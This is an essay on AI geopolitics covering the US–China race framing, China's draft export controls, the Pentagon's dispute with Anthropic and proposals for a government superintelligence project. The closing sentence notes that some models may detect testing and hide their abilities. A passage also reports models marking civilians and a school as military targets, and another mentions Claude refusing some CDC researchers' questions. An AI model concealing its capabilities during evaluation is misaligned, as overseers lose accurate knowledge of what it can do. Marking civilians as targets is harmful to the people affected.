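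On 16 October 2026 Beijing went further and proposed export controls of its own. The draft covers 23 AI technologies, including models, agents, chip designs and computing clusters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a company would need a licence to export the weights or private source code of a model that meets any one of three conditions:

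- Its training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety.

As of 20 October, no released Chinese model had reached the limit on training compute, and the largest had used about a fifth of that amount. Four, including Kimi K3, had passed 2 trillion parameters. Chinese developers often save compute by building very large models that use only a small share of their parameters for each task, so a limit on size covers models that a limit on training compute would miss.

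While officials consider the draft, companies must register any export of the listed technologies in advance, including any transfer of control to a foreign owner. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, and Beijing had to use a security review to undo the deal. Under the new rules, the seller would need an export licence.

The draft exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler, sometimes automatic, licences for open-source exports. The commerce ministry says it wants to prevent attacks on infrastructure and keep AI under human control. ChinaTalk suggests the draft is also meant to protect Chinese companies' inventions. A government could have these motives without racing to superintelligence, and one that wanted to hide its best work would have started by stopping companies from publishing it. However, once officials have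 a licensing system, they could quickly tighten it if they changed their minds about openness.

### Would China use superintelligence to dominate?

The Chinese military uses AI. The Cipher Brief describes autonomous drone programmes, research on drone swarms and the use of DeepSeek's models in military healthcare. American intelligence agencies said in 2025 that the Chinese military probably planned to use language models to create fake news, impersonate people and help run cyberattacks. The Pentagon has its own AI programmes, including a strategy for faster adoption that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed in January 2026. Both militaries are adopting a useful technology, as they would whether or not either government sought world domination.

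Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, says he rarely finds in China the American story of one lab crossing a frontier and starting a new era for humanity. The Communist Party's obsession with control could also make it wary of superintelligence, since an AI that nobody could correct would threaten its rule. We can't tell from this what the party would do with a superintelligence that obeyed it. Advocates of American leadership who argue from risk don't need to know, but politicians who say China is seeking domination through superintelligence are claiming knowledge they don't have.

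### Who promotes the race framing?

Race framing means describing AI development as a contest between the United States and China that one side must win. In "The Most Dangerous Fiction", a book chapter, Ó hÉigeartaigh compares this rhetoric with what China is doing. He finds it plausible that AI could one day speed up its own development so much that the leader's advantage became permanent. But he disputes that China is racing for that advantage, a story he calls "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues).

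"When the Chips Are Down", an April 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim, is about who those actors are. Transformer's article, by one of the four, draws on it and traces the framing from 2017 through newspaper advertisements, industry papers, congressional testimony and companies' advice to the government. The speakers wanted quite different things:

| Policy | Who cited competition with China | What they stood to gain |
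|---|---|---|
| More military spending on AI | Palantir, Scale AI | Pentagon contracts |
| Tighter controls on chips | Eric Schmidt's 2021 commission, Anthropic | For Anthropic, weaker Chinese competitors |
| Looser controls on chips | Nvidia | Sales in China |
| Lighter regulation | Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI | Fewer restrictions on their products |

Some of the appeals to Chinese competition were crude. Transformer cites a New Yorker report that Sam Altman told American spy agencies in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in public funding so that OpenAI could compete. One official concluded that it was a sales pitch. In 2018, after a scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting work on facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese competitors.

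The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Over roughly the same period, Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion and Scale AI won one worth $249 million. Alexandr Wang, then Scale's chief executive, had told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His warning may have helped sales, though the Pentagon might have bought the same systems without it.

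Companies have used the China argument most persistently against regulation. In 2024 a website paid for by Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that SB 1047, a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's 2025 advice to the White House mentions China more than 30 times and invokes it in every proposal, including one for looser copyright rules. By then politicians from both parties were using the same framing. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell on the need to beat China. They spoke at a hearing where Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms-race framing a critical asset for American AI firms because it wins them government patronage.

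Commercial interest explains the export controls less well. Chip companies opposed strict controls, and several of the officials who designed them came from research institutes, where they had worried about AGI for years. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, provided much of the institutes' funding. Transformer discloses that the foundation, since renamed, is its main funder. People in this group seem to have sincerely believed that whoever built AGI first might keep a permanent advantage, and such beliefs can influence policy as much as lobbying does.

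People who want to keep chips from China and people who want to sell them there have both argued that "we must beat China." The argument therefore settles very little about policy, which may partly explain its popularity. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, calls it an open secret in Washington that people can get anything done by attaching the word "China" to it.

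### Securitisation

Political scientists call this kind of argument securitisation, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures seem justified. It succeeds when someone with authority says that a threat endangers the existence of something people value, usually the state, and the audience accepts the claim. The government may then do things that voters and legislators would normally refuse, such as confining people to their homes in a pandemic or detaining terrorism suspects without trial.

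The number of people a danger kills doesn't determine whether governments treat it this way. Gideon Futerman, a critic of Aschenbrenner, asks readers to imagine a coal plant near a border whose smoke kills ten people a year in the neighbouring country. Nobody would expect the neighbour to bomb it. If a missile killed five people instead, the neighbour might seriously consider bombing the launch site. The responses differ partly because the governments have different aims, but also because people have learned to see only some deaths as attacks.

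Futerman draws on a 2023 study in which Nathan Sears examined ten attempts to get great powers to act on dangers to all humanity, including atomic weapons, biological weapons, the ozone hole, global warming and AI. Sears found that people usually described the danger either as a threat to everybody, which required countries to restrain themselves together, or as a threat to the nation, which had to stay ahead of its rivals. When the national account prevailed, the great powers generally failed to deal with the common danger. After 1945, for example, proposals to put atomic energy under international control failed because of the fear of losing an atomic arms race.

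Futerman thinks Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness presents AI mainly as a matter of national security. He counts 31 uses of "national security" and six of "humanity". Of seven uses of "existential", he finds three about a race with China and only one that clearly refers to the danger AI poses to humanity. He argues that the wording matters because if Aschenbrenner persuades officials that national survival depends on AI supremacy, they will race even if nobody is racing against them, and they will treat safety measures as distractions.

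The word count is the weakest part of this critique. Aschenbrenner discusses loss of control at length, and he wants a lead partly so that America can use some of it for safety. Futerman's better point is that governments don't usually use a lead this way once an issue is securitised. When a government believes that survival depends on being first, an official who proposes giving up three months of the lead has to explain why the country should risk its survival. Trump's refusal of a slowdown in September 2026 is what Futerman would have predicted.

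It is harder to show that the story causes the failure. Governments may talk about national survival because they are already rivals, and if so, different language wouldn't have saved the plans for atomic energy. Stalin restarted Soviet atomic research during the Second World War, after his spies reported on British and American work. The three countries were allies then, and nobody was making speeches about a race. Sears's more successful cases may also have been easier. Chemical companies could replace the gases that damaged the ozone layer, and no country expected those gases to make it the dominant power.

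Futerman wants governments to treat superintelligent AI itself as a threat to humanity, not as an ordinary product. That view could also lead to exceptional measures, such as close monitoring of every large data centre, so people who distrust emergency powers may dislike it nearly as much as Aschenbrenner's.

### An interested speaker can be right

A company that profits from fear of China may still describe China accurately. Palantir sells software to the military, which is a reason to check its chief executive's claims against evidence about China. Some people with no AI products to sell also see a race. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), for example, describes two "barely controlled" AI races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers.

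US officials also use this framing freely. In June 2026 Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called America the superhero and China the supervillain of AI (Quaggin, 2026, *US ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest*). Two days earlier Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the biggest risk in AI was China getting ahead. Lobbyists may have influenced them, but both had their own reasons to worry about China. Competition is a theme outside the United States too. A study featured by the British International Studies Association compared 81 official documents published by the United States, China and the European Union between 2016 and mid-2023. It found that all three present AI as a technology that will change relations between powers. This supports the claim that China wants to lead, but it provides little evidence about superintelligence.

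Another reply is that Chinese leaders would hide a race to superintelligence. Carlos Perez, of the security company TrustedSec, told The Cipher Brief that China has unpublished models whose abilities outsiders can't judge, and that the gap with America might be smaller or larger than it looks. A small team with a new method could work in secret, but a national project would be harder to hide because it would need hundreds of thousands of advanced chips in buildings that satellites can photograph. Beijing also tends to announce its industrial priorities, since it has to tell thousands of local officials and companies what to build.

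China could also join the race late. The Soviet Union turned its modest atomic research into a crash programme only after Hiroshima, in August 1945, and tested a bomb four years later. Chinese AI companies would start from a much better position, with models about half a year behind the American ones. If Beijing ordered them to pool their chips, one company could within months have far more compute than any Chinese company has now, though still much less than the American leaders. Evidence that China isn't racing today therefore doesn't guarantee that it won't be in 2028. Early signs worth watching for include the state taking over private data centres and the best companies ceasing to publish their weights.

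### Could the framing create the race?

*Counter-considerations on AI arms races* reports that many advocates say China would race whatever America did. If that is true, calling AI development a race does little harm abroad. Critics reply that the framing could bring about the race it describes. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports on a collection of Cambridge essays whose contributors think the framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can become self-fulfilling.

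One way this could happen is through arguments inside China. Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House released its AI Action Plan, which opens by announcing a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at one meeting said the plan made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. They had to ask their government for restraint while the United States was publicly promising to win.

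American actions probably matter more than American words. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect in which Washington tightens its controls, China looks for ways to retaliate, possibly around Taiwan, and each side sees its fears confirmed. Even if every American politician stopped talking about a race, Chinese officials would still see the chip controls, the hundreds of billions of dollars going into data centres, and the companies whose stated aim is superintelligence, so calmer language alone would not reassure them.

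The "missile gap" is a useful precedent. In the late 1950s American politicians and air force officers warned that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that it had only a handful. The United States still deployed a thousand Minuteman missiles, and within about a decade the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States. Soviet leaders had several reasons to build them, including their humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis and the American build-up, which had begun partly because of a gap that didn't exist.

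Americans have talked about an AI race since 2017, but so far this has not proved a self-fulfilling prophecy. Nine years later, China still has no known crash programme for superintelligence. This is only slightly reassuring, because for most of those years the talk was about leadership in AI generally. Superintelligence has been part of the official American argument only since about 2024, so Chinese leaders have had little time to react.

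The race framing can also do damage even if China doesn't respond to it. The Wire China's essay argues that the race to AGI is real but is between American companies, which use the prospect of Chinese AGI to resist regulation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would compete for customers and researchers even if China had no AI industry. In most industries, a government can slow this kind of competition with rules that bind every company equally, so that no company falls behind by obeying them. But legislators are much less likely to pass such rules if they believe that any rule could let China win the race.

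## What do American AI companies owe the national interest?

Many people who want the United States to lead in AI also think its AI companies have a duty to help. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner writes that American laboratories "have a duty to work with the intelligence community and the military", and that a lead in AI won't secure freedom if companies use it only to build "the best AI girlfriend apps". Speaking for Anthropic, Chhabra told a Senate subcommittee in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025) that AI companies have a responsibility "to put America's national security first". Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, argues in *The Technological Republic* (2025), written with Nicholas Zamiska, that Silicon Valley owes its rise to the country and that engineers should help defend it in return.

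Karp has a point, since public money paid for much of the early research on computers and the internet. But a company can also give back to its country by paying taxes or curing diseases, and many leading AI researchers grew up and studied elsewhere. Aschenbrenner argues from consequences rather than gratitude. He thinks democracy's survival depends on the American lead, so a company that could help and doesn't puts everyone's freedom at risk. His argument is strong if superintelligence is close and militarily decisive, but much weaker otherwise.

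Putting the national interest first could mean any of five things for a company:

- guarding its model weights against theft
- refusing to serve customers in hostile countries
- selling to the armed forces and the intelligence agencies
- letting the government decide how to use what it buys
- giving up profit when profit and security conflict

A company can accept some of these duties and reject others. Chhabra gave turning away customers as an example of putting security first, and he also wanted the military to have the best technology from every leading American laboratory. Holding both positions doesn't commit his company to letting the government use Claude however it likes, and within three months the company was fighting the government over how it could use Claude.

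### What the companies already do

No leading American company openly offers its best models in China. In September 2025 Anthropic went further and banned any company majority-owned from China or another restricted region, wherever it operates, so a Chinese group can no longer get around the rule by opening a subsidiary in Singapore. Chhabra said no other frontier company had done this, and Amodei later put the lost revenue at several hundred million dollars. The ban also benefits Anthropic by keeping out some of the companies most likely to distil Claude, though evidently not all of them, since American agencies have accused Chinese companies of copying Claude through resellers.

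American AI companies have become more willing to do military work. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025. OpenAI removed its blanket ban on military uses in January 2024, and that November Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies and their contractors. By July 2025 the Pentagon had signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI.

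The big companies now accept that they should serve the military, at least when they are paid, but they haven't settled who sets the terms.

### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

Anthropic was an unlikely company to fall out with the Pentagon. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts that American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and that Anthropic received a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. Its terms allowed military users to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive hacking, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and kills people without a human decision. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits and couldn't see what the military typed into Claude.

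In the autumn of 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

In a new AI strategy issued on 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. The order appeared under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". Most of the strategy is about speed. Hegseth wanted the military to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and he told the department to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than using imperfectly aligned AI, which may not do quite what its makers intended.

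Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits. He said Claude wasn't yet reliable enough to run lethal weapons, a technical judgement that Anthropic was well placed to make and that a better model could change. He objected to mass surveillance on the grounds that AI enables kinds of spying that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic may be right about that, but how much spying Americans should tolerate is a political question, and a software company has no special authority to answer it.

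The department worried that a supplier might get in the way during a battle. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who led the negotiations, says Anthropic's leaders told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. An officer facing incoming missiles can't wait for a company to answer the phone. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), media reports identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

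On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would either label it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off, or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits. He was threatening to treat the company as either a danger to national security or essential to it. Amodei replied publicly that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

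On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, a ban the government has since conceded he had no legal authority to impose. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws. The next day Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

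### How two courts disagreed

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company on 27 August 2026, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against it 2–1 on 25 September.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| What the law covers | Sabotage by an "adversary" | Sabotage or manipulation by "any person" |
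| Must the supplier mean harm? | Yes | No |
| Why Hegseth acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Effect of the steps he skipped | Enough to make the designation unlawful | Harmless |

Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for constitutionally protected speech. Michael wrote the department's four-page memo, although the rules call for an assessment by the department's intelligence chief. He said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government also abandoned its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude once the military was using it, and accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other AI whose workings are opaque.

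Judge Gregory Katsas of the D.C. Circuit reasoned that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude by training it to refuse some tasks, even if the company has "noble intentions". The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought FASCSA also required malice, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

The judges also drew opposite conclusions from the same incidents. Claude had refused to answer some questions from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The Washington majority took this as evidence that Claude might refuse orders in a military operation. Lin pointed out that the researchers had used the ordinary commercial model instead of the government version, and that Anthropic had fixed the problem. Her account is more convincing on the facts, but the appeals court considered only whether Hegseth's fear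 was reasonable.

The Washington ruling could affect many other companies. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* says the government may now be able to use the law against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. For example, the law might apply to a drone maker whose software prevents takeoff near airports, if the secretary found that this endangered national security. But the order is narrower than Hegseth's original ban. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* says contractors can't use Claude on military contracts to which officials apply the order, but can generally keep using it elsewhere.

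Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because the circuit has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

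Meanwhile the military has been replacing Claude. According to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), it used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, but as of September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael said on television that the company was still "definitely" a supply chain risk. *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) quotes him complaining that Anthropic forbids the use of Claude for battlefield management and weapons development.

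This complaint is broader than the one in February, when Anthropic's terms allowed weapons development. Michael may have had in mind rules Anthropic announced on 8 October, which bar customers from using Claude to build targeting software or turn drones into weapons. If so, the two sides are now further apart than when the talks failed.

### Who decides what the national interest is?

Hegseth answered that the president and the American people decide, "not unelected tech executives". Amodei agreed that the department, not a private company, makes military decisions. They disagreed about whether a company is making a military decision when it declines to sell one use of its product.

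This wasn't much of a veto, although Hegseth called it one, because the department could replace Anthropic. Hegseth himself had told the company that he had "many other vendors to choose from". The department had a better argument about software it buys indirectly, because an officer may not know that a contractor's planning tool runs on Claude until the tool refuses a request. In an early analysis, Lawfare found the designation unlawful but accepted that Claude raised some real concerns about reliability.

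Hegseth's argument would be much stronger if only one company had superintelligence. The government couldn't go elsewhere, so the company's refusal would be a veto over the country's most powerful weapon. But in February 2026, several companies had models good enough for the Pentagon to use.

The executive branch was also divided over where the national interest lay. In April, less than two months after the ban, White House officials were discussing with Amodei how to work together on Claude Mythos, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun using it. Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment". Wanting a company's help in finding software flaws while keeping its models out of weapons is hard to reconcile with the claim that the company was too hostile to trust, though it isn't absurd in itself.

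An "all lawful uses" clause lets the military do anything that Congress and the constitution haven't forbidden, so it's up to Congress to set any further limits. That seems right for a democracy, provided that Congress keeps up. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses of AI, but for now contracts have to fill the gaps in the law. Congress wasn't an effective check on the designation either. The law behind the San Francisco case requires the secretary to tell congressional committees which milder measures he considered. Hegseth sent six identical letters that didn't mention any, and Congress didn't ask for more.

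Judges can decide whether an official followed the law, but neither court ruled on whether Claude should guide weapons. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Washington court refused in April to suspend the designation, saying it didn't want to manage "how, and through whom" the department obtains AI during a war. Courts are usually cautious about overruling the military in wartime, so a company can't count on them when the stakes are highest.

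Voters can replace a president, but elections are years apart and involve many issues, and much of what the military does with AI is secret. The public learned about this dispute largely through press leaks and Amodei's statements. If the government can punish a company for speaking up, voters will hear less about how the government uses AI. Lin's ruling on free speech may therefore matter more for democratic control than who supplies the Pentagon.

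A company knows its own model better than any of these institutions do, but sometimes not well enough. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* describes an experiment in which the testing firm Vals AI asked models to draw boxes around military targets in computer-generated battle scenes and real satellite images. Given a plain request, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 marked at least one target in 73 percent of its responses. Claude Opus 5.5 boxed 14 separate civilians in one scene. It also marked a school next to an Iranian military compound in 69 percent of its responses, while OpenAI's models never did.

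These were newer, commercial models, so the results don't show how Claude behaved when the military used it. They support Amodei's view that Claude can't be trusted to pick targets. They also suggest that the department's fear of refusals is exaggerated and that Anthropic's written rules do little to restrain its models. Anthropic called the results "not acceptable" and said it was adding safeguards.

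A sensible division of labour would let companies refuse a use and say why, let the government buy from someone else, and have Congress set lasting limits. OpenAI's experience suggests the Pentagon can accept some limits. The company says its contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

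That sounds almost identical to what Anthropic wanted, but the contract language OpenAI published in early 2026 was weaker. It allowed use for all lawful purposes and ruled out autonomous weapons only where the law or the department's own policy already required human control. The department could therefore loosen the limit by changing its policy. OpenAI's July principles are firmer, but whether they bind the department depends on the current contract terms.

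### Humanity, conscience and foreign customers

OpenAI said in its 2018 charter that its main duty is to humanity, and Anthropic also describes its mission as benefiting humanity. Advocates of American leadership see no conflict between this and the national interest, because they think humanity is better off if the United States leads. That may often be true, but the two could conflict if Anthropic's model Mythos found a flaw in software used worldwide. An American spy agency might want to keep the flaw secret and exploit it, while almost everyone else would be safer if Anthropic had it repaired.

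The companies already treat foreigners differently from Americans. Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance protected only Americans, and its terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence. A company that took its duty to humanity literally would have to explain why foreigners deserve less protection than Americans.

Employees may object even if their company doesn't. Staff from OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their competitor, and so did retired senior officers and a group of Catholic theologians. Karp answers that people who refuse to work on defence still enjoy the protection that others provide. That is a fair criticism of someone who thinks all military work is beneath them, though it is less fair to an engineer who will help defend the country but won't build a tool for watching its citizens. If AI replaces soldiers and police officers, the engineers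 who build it will be among the few people left who can refuse. They also have some leverage, since a company that drives away its best researchers could lose its lead.

Chhabra wants the world to run American models on American chips, but a foreign government may hesitate to depend on a company that has promised to put America's security first. Advocates can reply that Chinese suppliers are under even more pressure to obey their government. A company that has stood up to its own government may also look more trustworthy abroad. But customers learned from the February ban that a contract dispute in Washington could threaten their supplier. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to express fear, confusion or doubt about working with it.

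Some people also suspect that companies talk about national security mainly to win favourable rules, as many have done when lobbying against regulation. One test of a company's sincerity is whether it acts on security concerns when doing so costs it money. Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers passes this test fairly well, but its support for chip controls is weaker evidence because the controls also hold back its competitors.

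Anthropic took a bigger gamble when it refused the Pentagon's terms to limit what its own government could do with AI. It feared that the government's measures, if they stood, would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Hegseth regarded the refusal as putting ideology above American lives, while Anthropic said it was defending democratic values. The company went public in November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, so the damage was evidently bearable, though it might have been much worse if Lin hadn't blocked the wider ban in March.

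## Should the government build superintelligence itself?

The government could avoid depending on private companies for superintelligence by taking charge of building it. Aschenbrenner thinks this will happen whether or not anyone likes the idea. In *The Project*, an essay in Situational Awareness, he predicts some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. Superintelligence would follow by 2030. He imagines an arrangement like the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, private companies that build weapons to the government's order, so the researchers wouldn't necessarily become military employees.

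### Why a company might not be enough

Aschenbrenner thinks no private company could protect its model weights if stealing them became the top priority of Chinese intelligence. Staff would need extreme vetting and constant monitoring, and the data centres might need protection from physical attack. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND finding that companies may be unable to stop a determined state without government help. But the government can help guard a laboratory without owning it, and spies can infiltrate state projects too. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb while working on the Manhattan Project.

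He also wants a clear chain of command, because he fears that a chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the government. He has little faith in the special boards AI companies set up to restrain their executives, which he says failed their first test. He presumably means OpenAI, whose nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days. A government project would put the same power within a president's reach, which is also dangerous.

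Aschenbrenner's other reason is that start-ups are unfit to make the decisions an intelligence explosion would require. Suppose safety tests on a new model are ambiguous. Delaying the next training run by three months would give researchers time to investigate, but spies report that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. A company might never see that report, and it couldn't make its competitors wait too. He thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow, whereas a single project could decide for everyone.

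He admits that it might decide badly. Central control makes pausing easier only if the person in charge wants to pause. If a merged project had answered to Trump in September 2026, when he refused a slowdown, it would presumably have carried on at full speed.

### The forecast so far

Aschenbrenner expected a frightening demonstration, such as an AI hacking critical systems by itself, to help alert Washington. Claude Mythos came fairly close to this in April 2026, at least in tests. He also thought the discovery of Chinese spies in American laboratories might cause a stir. The closest thing so far is American agencies' accusation of distillation in September, but that kind of copying doesn't require spies.

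The political response has been very different from the one he described. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are still competitors, and Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, which would complicate a merger. Both chambers of Congress have rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, a small fraction of the trillions in his scenario.

Aschenbrenner's forecast still has two years left, and he always expected officials to act late. At the start of the American atomic effort, Enrico Fermi received only $6,000 for his research, and for months officials ignored a British report on the feasibility of a bomb. The full programme began in December 1941. In March 2020 the government went within weeks from largely ignoring Covid to emergency spending of more than 10 percent of GDP. A comparable shock could still produce a government project by the end of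 2028. Without one, a merger of the leading companies looks unlikely.

The Manhattan Project is also a poor guide for 2026. No company was building atomic bombs in 1941, so the government had to create the industry. Today private companies already have the money, the researchers and a working product, and a government project would have to take these over or persuade the companies to share them.

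### A Manhattan Project for AGI

Five months after Aschenbrenner's essays came out, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program." This was the first of 32 recommendations in the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 members voted to approve.

The commission named two specific measures. Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies and would fund them, though the commission didn't say how much money this would take. Congress usually funds agencies a year at a time, while a company building a data centre wants customers for much longer. The defense secretary would also give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority in the system for defence orders, so a factory with one electrical transformer left would have to sell it to a buyer with the rating before a buyer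 without one.

Both measures would help private companies build faster, but neither would create a government laboratory. The recommendation is closer to a subsidy with priority access to supplies than to the secret project its name suggests. It does not say who would run the programme, who would own the resulting AI or how anyone would keep it under control.

The published evidence for such urgency is thin. The USCC's technology chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), found the United States ahead in advanced chips, total compute and AI models, and cited an estimate that Chinese chipmakers were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced processors. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the journalist Garrison Lovely searched the commission's 793-page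 report for support for that claim and found that AGI came up only where the commission recommended racing to build it.

Lovely also lists technical errors, such as references to a product called "ChatGPT-3" that never existed. These errors are embarrassing but matter less than the missing evidence. The commission received classified briefings, some of which went into a classified annex, so its members may have known more than they could publish, but voters and most outside experts had no way to check.

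### What the Genesis Mission is

On 24 November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), that compares it to the Manhattan Project "in urgency and ambition". The order mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, though the comparison has led some people to see the mission as the government's own attempt at AGI.

The mission aims to apply AI to science. The Energy Department is to connect its supercomputers, laboratories and data in one platform, train models for particular sciences, and build AI agents that test hypotheses and run experiments. The official goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade (Department of Energy, 2025).

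Its first-year cohort of 297 projects fits that description. Executive Gov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* lists work on fusion, geothermal energy, rare-earth elements and enzyme design, at an average of about $13 million each. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes the awards as advancing "Super Intelligence (SI)" for science, but this is the new federal name for AI in general. Bennet's *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) reports that the department is also developing a model, Genesis-Science-1, with the company Arcee and plans to publish its weights, which a secret weapons project would be unlikely to do.

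The budget is also far too small for a race to superintelligence. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports commitments of more than $5 billion from about 15 federal agencies and $2.5 billion from industry, much of it in computing time and access to models. At their projected 2026 rate of investment, the largest American technology companies would spend $7.5 billion in less than four days. After Congress rejected the $1.2 billion request, a Senate committee's draft offered at most $468 million for the mission's work in three offices. The mission's director, Darío Gil, says money is limiting its impact. He has also disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to the mission, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

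A later president could still build on Genesis. It already has agreements with companies, rules for vetting users, and secure government computers. It lacks most of the compute and the staff who know how to train a frontier model.

### Short of a takeover

A government could gain more control without running the laboratories by requiring a licence to train any model above a certain size. Every company would have to wait for approval, so none would lose ground by being careful, and officials could refuse before a dangerous model existed. But applicants would understand their systems much better than the officials judging them. Nuclear regulators can ask a reactor's designers to show that they expect a large meltdown less than once in 10,000 years, but Hastings-Woodhouse says nobody can yet make a full safety case for AI much more advanced than today's. For now, a strict licence would therefore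 work as a ban, while a lenient one would mostly produce paperwork that large companies can afford more easily than small ones.

Compulsory testing would demand less of companies. Under an order that President Biden signed in 2023, developers had to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and share the results of their safety tests, although they could choose the tests. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A stricter version could specify the tests and give officials early warning of dangerous skills, with little burden on companies beyond a short delay. But a test before release may come too late, since a company can use a model for its own research months earlier. Some models may also detect that they are being tested and hide what they can do.

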